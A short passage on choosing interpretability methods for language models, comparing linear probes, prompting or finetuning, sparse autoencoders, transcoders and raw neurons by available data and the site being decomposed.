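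The choice of method depends first on the available data, then on the site being decomposed. If labelled examples of a known concept are available, a linear probe is a sensible first choice for detecting it, and prompting or finetuning for steering towards it, because SAEs have not reliably beaten these methods. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows yet what to look for, as with the question marks in DeepMind's data. For tracing a computation through MLPs, transcoders have an advantage over SAEs in principle, and the model's own neurons are the baseline to beat. No comparison has yet used an SAE and a transcoder to explain the same behaviour, then tested their predictions by intervening on the original model.
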